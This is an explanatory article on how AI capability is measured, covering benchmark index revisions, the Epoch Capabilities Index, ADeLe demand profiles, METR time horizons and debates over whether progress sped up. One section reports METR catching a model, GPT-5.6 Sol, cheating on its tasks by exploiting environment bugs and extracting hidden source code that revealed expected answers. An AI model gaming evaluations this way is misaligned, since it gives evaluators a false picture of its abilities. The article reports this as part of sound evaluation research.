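The company keeps replacing tests because a fixed set would eventually saturate. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which the top models had largely mastered, and added harder tests. Aigazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading* lists the scores under version 3.0, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* lists those under version 4.0.

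| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 73 | 51 | −22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, high reasoning | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The models had not become worse. The changes also differ by model, so adding a constant to the new scores would not make them comparable with the old ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro under the old version and 1 point ahead under the new one.

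Joining the best published scores into one line would make AI capability appear to fall twice. The line would start at 73 in late 2025 and fall to 51 in January 2026. It would then rise to at least 65 by 1 September, when Artificial Analysis published results for Claude Fable 5.1, and fall to 58 in late October, when Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5.

A revision can also change the gaps between scores. Models can run at different effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5, and the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. A 10-point lead in version 5 may therefore correspond to a smaller lead in version 4.3.

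Scores sometimes change because of which questions are kept. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, and version 5 uses the 40 left after removing those that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on these 40. A model with that score that also solved the other 30 would get 78% on the full set. The software that marks the answers can also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis upgraded its grader models and one test, and reported a slight increase in scores.

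None of this is a serious problem for a customer choosing between models today, as long as all the scores come from the same version. Replacing tests that no longer separate the best models even helps that customer. But these changes are a problem for measuring progress over time, and the company now has a second index for that purpose.

### The Progress Index

The Progress Index v1, released with version 5, uses item response theory to estimate general capability across Artificial Analysis' evaluations. The company's *AI Trends* charts progress over time with this index, using each model's highest-scoring effort setting. It still uses the Intelligence Index to compare leading models.

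An item response model can distinguish a harder test from a weaker AI model. When a hard test replaces an easy one in an average, every AI model's score drops. An item response model instead gives the new test a higher difficulty, provided that enough AI models have taken both tests. The blogger datamager, who independently built a similar index, compares this in *The AI Progress Number* to the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its questions change every year, but a score from 2015 is comparable to one from 2025.

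The Progress Index uses the same kind of statistics as the ECI, and its main advantage is that its data are more consistent. Ho and colleagues note that many outside scores in their table came from different harnesses, even for the same benchmark. The ECI's advantage is that many different organisations chose and ran its tests. If both indexes showed the same change in the frontier, that would be better evidence than either alone, though they share some tests and both assume that capability is one number.

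### Is one number enough?

Giving each model a single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists find this pattern in people's test results and call the shared part the general factor. The good fit that Ho and colleagues found is evidence of a general factor in AI scores too.

Some of that factor may reflect the passage of time. Newer models are usually larger or better trained than older ones, and they improve on nearly everything. A sample that runs from early open models to GPT-5 will therefore show a strong general factor, even if strengths vary a lot among models of similar capability. In Epoch AI's older table, for example, three models have an ECI of 138.6 but very different results on the competition maths problems.

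| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, without extended reasoning | 138.6 | 40% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 138.6 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 preview | 138.6 | 73% |

Anyone choosing a model for maths would learn more from the last column than from the index. Claude models have strengths outside maths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers treat these results as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

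*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay by Epoch AI, explains a model's benchmark scores first by its general capability and then by how closely its pattern of strengths resembles Claude's.

The results of version 5 of the Intelligence Index support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest overall score but leads only three of the nine tests, and five other models lead the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 overall but has the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

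One response is to calculate a separate index for each field. Epoch AI does this for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and puts the results on the same scale as the general index. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on maths tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) instead fits four numbers per model, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It also adds human groups to the scale. Four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution, which suggests the data are too sparse to estimate so many numbers reliably.

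### Profiles from the content of the questions

The ECI infers a test's difficulty from how models score on it. Zhou and colleagues instead use ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) to assess what each question demands across 18 dimensions, which cover cognitive skills and fields of knowledge.

Its first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated every question on every dimension, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand), and its ratings agreed with human ratings on a sample. For spatial and physical reasoning, for example, copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complex machine is level 5.

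To measure a model's ability on one dimension, the method selects the questions that demand at least as much of that dimension as of any other. It then fits an S-curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The ability score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Repeating this for every dimension gives a profile of the model's abilities. A model might score 5 in one field of knowledge and 3 in spatial reasoning, and these scores need not be combined into a single rank.

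Such a score also has a concrete meaning, because each level's definition describes the tasks. Adding a new model can change other models' scores in the ECI, but not on this scale, because the difficulty ratings do not depend on how other models perform.

Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores in the profiles mostly followed model size, while reasoning and abstraction scores were higher in models that reason step by step before answering. The ratings predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly about as well as other methods or better, and they held up much better on unfamiliar kinds of questions. They also showed that many benchmarks, especially reasoning benchmarks, require abilities outside their stated subject or don't require some that they claim to test.

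ADeLe also has difficulty with models whose abilities are uneven. Suppose a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology, and a model has level 6 in mathematics but only level 1 in biology. The model will probably fail because of the biology, but ADeLe counts the failure against its mathematics score. The failure doesn't affect the biology score, because ADeLe excludes this question when calculating that score.

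The method is also least reliable for the strongest models, which matter most for tracking the frontier. No question in the first version is rated above 5, so any higher score is extrapolated from easier questions. The questions contain only text, and models answer them without tools, so the profile does not cover the work of agents. Extending the method would require harder questions and new dimensions for agent tasks.

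## What does the length of task an AI can complete tell us?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, which is simpler than ADeLe's method. It reports a model's ability as a time horizon, and a horizon of two hours is easier to explain than an index score of 150.

### From human times to a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collected self-contained tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that software can check. The January 2026 version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, ranging from one-second decisions to projects of more than 20 hours.

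METR then times people on the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. If nobody has attempted or completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

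Each model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits an S-curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve the ECI uses, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that METR gets the difficulty from human times before any model takes the test. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two minutes is the same step as going from one hour to two hours.

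The success rate is 50% when t equals h. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which gives h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% and 80%

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The first is 10.7 times the second, which means that β is about 0.58. At that slope, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The formula then gives these success rates:

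| Length of task for a human | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model would probably fail about one in five half-hour tasks like METR's, even though its headline time horizon is almost ten times as long.

The failures cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the same suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only some of its failures.

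According to METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The curve for Opus 4.5 would give a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but that figure means very little. A real measurement, according to the note, would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

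The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks, because METR derives it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon. The Decoder took Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, as a sign that the model mainly does better on longer tasks, but that figure may partly be an artefact of the curve.

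In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR also found that a version of its analysis with one slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks. In that version, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so there is little evidence that some models are unusually reliable for their horizon.

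### The series since GPT-4

The table lists 50% horizons for some of the models that METR has tested on Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
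| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 announcement of Time Horizon 1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Mythos figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which repeats them from The Decoder.

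The uncertainty intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. They slightly overstate the uncertainty in comparisons, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR says in its limitations note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The rise in task length from minutes to hours is far larger than any of these errors.

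How fast the horizon doubles depends on the period and on the suite.

| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

This is why some articles about METR's chart give a doubling time of seven months and others give four or three. The original suite had 170 tasks and estimates for 33 models. The new suite has more tasks, but only 14 models have been re-estimated on it, all from 2023 or later. Its doubling time since 2019 therefore uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

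Changing the tasks made measured progress since 2023 about 20% faster. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. From Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, is 3.8 doublings away. That would take about two years if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and about 11 months if it doubles every 89 days.

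### The March 2026 correction

The January values in the table contain an error that METR fixed on 3 March. The program that fitted curves to the results penalised steep ones, so every curve came out too flat.

A strong model has mostly attempted tasks shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length and overstates the horizon. For a weak model, a flatter curve understates it. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The Opus 4.6 figure already includes the correction.

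Other changes to the analysis could lower recent values further. Fitting other reasonable curves reduces the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the drop to the large effect that a few tasks can have on a model's horizon.

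The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

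The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same amount, which doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Each doubling of task length is also probably not an equal step in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.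 This supports the claim in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model's success rate crosses 50% to find that length. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the other 26. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, since tasks whose lengths METR overestimated are more likely to be among the longest.

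Only 5 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30, so a single task changes a model's success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR's February 2026 progress report described the suite as nearly saturated, and when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore means that the model has reached the limit of what the suite can reliably measure, and we can infer very little from it about how much longer a task the model could complete.

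A shortage of tasks was a problem even at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which frontier models progressed during 2025. A developer who trained on similar tasks could have moved its models much higher on the chart.

### How cheating changes the result

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

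| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Counting them as successes credits the model for work it did not do. The usual rule seems the most sensible of the three, though it may underestimate capability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Any cheating that METR missed would push the estimate too high.

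METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research. It also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be part of the problem.

### Longer tasks, and a measure in dollars

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's next round of measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, explains that the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked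 models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has also tried measuring AI capability in money. Its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described in July, is the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. The first test used a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

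This approach avoids the pass-or-fail scoring that makes a benchmark suite saturate, and it includes the cost of experiments. But the human cost is very uncertain, and one contest is weak evidence about other research.

### What a horizon leaves out

METR warns that a horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. When AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a team could divide them up. A multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what was tried before.

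Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of about 10 to 25 minutes on these computer-use tasks.

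Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Developers can train models on this kind of task, and Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and maths, where answers are easy to check. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at minutes on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, compared with about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart.

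METR measures the length of a task by timing people who are new to it. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, but someone who has worked on the project for years might need much less time. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The tasks don't require working with other people either, while most human projects that last months do. According to METR's limitations note, a three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. The note's author doesn't think there is a right interpretation, because the suite had no tasks in which a model and a person exchange messages during the work.

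## Has progress sped up, or has the measuring scale bent?

Both METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen faster since 2024 than before. AI progress may have sped up, or a change in the tests may have made steady progress look faster.

### Jumps and slopes

Progress can depart from a trend by jumping once and then continuing at the old rate, or by lastingly changing its rate. The two are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an index is at 130 and rises 6 points a year. If it jumps 6 points and then continues at the old rate, it will be at 140.5 after nine months. It will reach the same level in that time if it instead starts rising 14 points a year. After two years the difference is obvious, because the index is at 148 with the jump and 158 with the faster rate.

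AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in the history of technology, measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. This makes it possible to compare jumps in quantities with different units. The calculation is

size of jump = (new score − old score) / earlier yearly rate − years between the two

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's 2026 ECI table, o1-preview has a score of 135.8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released twelve weeks earlier, has 130.0. How large this 5.8-point jump looks depends on which earlier rate of progress we compare it with.

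| Baseline | Earlier rate | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 0.5 years |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 points a year | 0.9 years |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 points a year | 1.5 years |

These rates come from an older Epoch AI table that goes back further and has the same two anchor models. So o1-preview was either half a year or a year and a half ahead of schedule, and no new test result could settle which.

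Neither the highest nor the lowest rate is a solid baseline. The highest relies on a rise from 104.0 to 118.6 in just over three months, between DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Few benchmarks cover those models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with any ECI estimate from before 2023. The lowest relies on a single model, GPT-4, whose interval in the newer table runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The rate between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore be anything from zero to 7 points a year.

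The apparent speed-up also depends on the baseline. A later rate of 14 points a year is 1.7 times a baseline of 8.3 points a year, but 4.2 times a baseline of 3.3.

Jumps are common in other technologies, so one large step is weak evidence of a new rate of progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 29 capabilities of electronic components, using a database of about 1.7 million product records. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the frontier rose by more than about 26%. Most runs of such years (77.8%) lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year's gain made up 79.3% of the total on average. That share is high partly because every period had to start with a large gain. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated from the year of an advance would usually have been far too optimistic.

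### When did the ECI speed up?

Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI trend using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fit best.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
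| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used statistics that penalise the extra flexibility. Two lines still came out ahead, by a factor of about 6 on one measure and 14 on another. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 record-setting models, two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples. This is decent evidence that one straight line is wrong, though Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

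The date is hard to explain if reasoning models caused the change, because the first ones came out five months later. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for time horizons. It dates the faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without step-by-step reasoning already follow it.

The method may explain the early date. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fit could not represent a jump. In the newer table, the best reasoning model of September 2024 scored 3.9 points higher than the best other model that month. If that gap was a real jump, and the rate also rose from 6 to 14 points a year, the two lines would meet in March 2024, about six months before the jump, even though nothing changed then.

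The older table also appears to contain a dating error in one of the 17 points used in the fit, which would shift the fitted break earlier. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, but the newer table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The older table probably combined the September version's score with the May version's date.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI did a more careful study in April 2026, this time with statistical models that could include a jump. It compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, one was a line with at most one bend, and one had separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from one only slightly steeper than a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

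A flexible curve can fit past data well by following the noise, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how well they predicted the scores of models released in the following months. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again until it reached the end of the data. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

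Epoch AI did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line through the data since 2023, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

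Using separate lines relies on hindsight, because no forecaster in June 2024 knew that reasoning models would deserve a line of their own. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that happened within a few months. The new models wrote out their reasoning and used more computing power per answer, and developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

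It also can't establish the trend's current shape. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate straight lines. The straight lines imply that the speed-up happened once and is over, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it is still going on.

Later ECI data favour a one-time change. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over shorter periods the rate varies so much that the newest release alone is a poor guide to the trend. From GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the frontier rose 3.2 points in seven weeks, or about 24 points a year. Over the next seven weeks, up to Claude Fable 5 in June, it rose 0.8 points, or about 6 points a year.

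At 14 points a year, the frontier would have risen from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June to about 169 in late November. Globaia's chart shows it at 174. That might be the start of another speed-up, but the scale has also changed since June. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November 2026 on moving the ECI to a Bayesian model, and a new statistical model can stretch the distances between scores. A fair comparison would score old and new AI models on the same version of the index.

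### The case for a bent scale

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that studies like these cannot show whether AI progress has sped up, because neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon has equal steps.

Lewis's argument about the ECI starts with its S-curve. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, as does a rise from 73% to 88%. The two rises count as equal because of the curve's formula. If ability rose in proportion to the score, the second rise would be about two thirds as large as the first. The data provide little basis for choosing between these options. Lewis cites a comparison from the paper behind the ECI, in which a curve that is straight in the middle fitted about as well as the usual one, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

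This part of the argument is correct, but it only slightly weakens the claim of a speed-up. Changing the curve for every test at once mainly changes the gaps between neighbouring models. Lewis calls the effect relatively minor and expects the broad picture to hold.

The more serious problem is the assumption that every test has the same curve apart from its position and steepness. A chess puzzle set, a science quiz and a coding benchmark would all have to relate to general capability in the same way. If harder tests have a systematically different shape, the index could show a speed-up when progress was steady, or hide a real speed-up. If each test can have its own shape, the scores determine only how the models rank. There is no obvious reason to expect identical shapes, but nobody has shown that any differences are large enough to matter.

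The tests have also changed. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier benchmarks do. The ratio rose to about 2 when he removed a penalty that the index used to keep slopes, its measure of this sharpness, small.

A test with a steeper slope doesn't distort the index as long as the index uses the correct slope. If a model's ability rises by 10 points, the logarithm of its odds of a correct answer rises by 1.0 on a test with a slope of 0.10 and by 1.5 on a test with a slope of 0.15. The index divides each rise by the slope and gets 10 points both times. But if the later tests are really twice as steep as the earlier ones and the index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates gains on them by a third. Correcting that error would lower the measured speed-up from 1.85 to roughly 1.4, so progress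 would still have sped up.

The problem would be worse if the later tests measured different skills from the earlier ones. Many of the later tests involve maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. A model that improved mainly in these areas would then seem to improve in general. Lewis admits that the same pattern would appear if the index had handled the new tests correctly and progress had really sped up, and he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

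WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its index cannot speed up through a change of tests. It showed no speed-up, as Lewis's explanation predicts, but Epoch AI has another explanation. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect.

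METR's suite may have a similar break between two kinds of task. About a quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the others are longer projects that combine many such actions. Small improvements at each step can greatly increase success on a long task. For example, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the completion rate for 20-step tasks from 36% to 82%. Steady improvement in single steps could therefore produce faster gains once models move on to the long tasks. Lewis finds that scores on the suite start rising faster at about 25%, which is roughly where the short tasks end.

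If he is right, the agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is weaker evidence than it seems. Both could show a speed-up in 2024 because both began to rely on multi-step tests around the time models became good at them.

His last argument is against treating the time horizon itself as the amount of capability. In the data he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. Taken literally, the 426-minute step between them is more than all the progress from the beginning of AI research to Opus 4.5. Any exponential trend leads to the same conclusion, because each doubling adds more than all earlier doublings combined. This is a good reason not to equate minutes with capability, but it doesn't affect Epoch AI's study, which used the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings.

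### How much of the speed-up survives

One commenter on Lewis's essay said that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Epoch AI does caveat its results, and says the common factor behind the ECI is hard to interpret. But it also interprets the steeper slope as "a marked change in the rate of AI progress", the kind of claim Lewis rejects.

Another commenter compared AI capability with temperature. Different kinds of thermometer agree at the points used to calibrate them, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, but can differ in between. Scientists eventually settled on a scale through better theory and instruments. Lewis discusses the same history and thinks AI capability is harder to measure because it has very few such fixed points.

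A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to be linear, because it uses more data from more varied tests. Variety protects the index from a break in any one test suite's scale, but offers little protection if most new tests shifted towards reasoning at the same time. It also doesn't ensure that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability.

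People's impressions of AI models do not always match the measured gaps between them. Ho and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many users had been more impressed by the earlier advance. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later advance less noticeable, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable. Lewis thinks the gap sizes come mostly from the statistical model's assumptions. Users' impressions are poor evidence, but they are one of the few outside checks on these estimates.

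Part of the speed-up can be checked even if the scale's steps are unequal. In Epoch AI's newer table, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. No non-reasoning model scored higher until GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in late February 2025, so reasoning models reached this level about five and a half months earlier. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that gap, because it depends only on the models' ranking and release dates. The comparison is still rough, since the two scores' uncertainty intervals overlap and developers may have put less effort into non-reasoning models by then.

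That comparison supports a jump in September 2024, at least on the kinds of tests in the index. It provides no evidence about how fast scores rose afterwards, because the leading reasoning models soon scored above the range that other models had reached. The claim that progress has since been about twice as fast depends on comparing different parts of the scale, and Lewis's objections apply to such comparisons.

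The best way to narrow this down would be for evaluators to run one fixed set of tests, with questions from very easy to very hard, on models from 2023 to 2026 under the same harness. If the trend on that set still bends in 2024, a change of tests cannot be the cause. It would also help to recalculate the ECI with only the tests that existed before each model's release, or with tests of similar steepness. Lewis did not try a smaller selection of tests because he expected the data to become so sparse that even a real break might disappear. For METR, evaluators could check the trend on the long tasks alone, though models from before 2024 fail most of them.

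Another option is to use quantities that already have a unit. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary, since a dollar's value doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs from different models side by side. Extrapolation is risky even with a sound unit. A commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

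### Detecting the next speed-up

Researchers want to detect an acceleration early because AI systems might eventually do much of the work of AI research, which could make progress much faster. Ho and colleagues tested whether a capability index would reveal an acceleration soon enough. They simulated models that suddenly start improving twice as fast while benchmarks become harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores from the simulated abilities, then estimated the abilities from the scores alone. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the estimated break was sufficiently steep compared with the slope before it.

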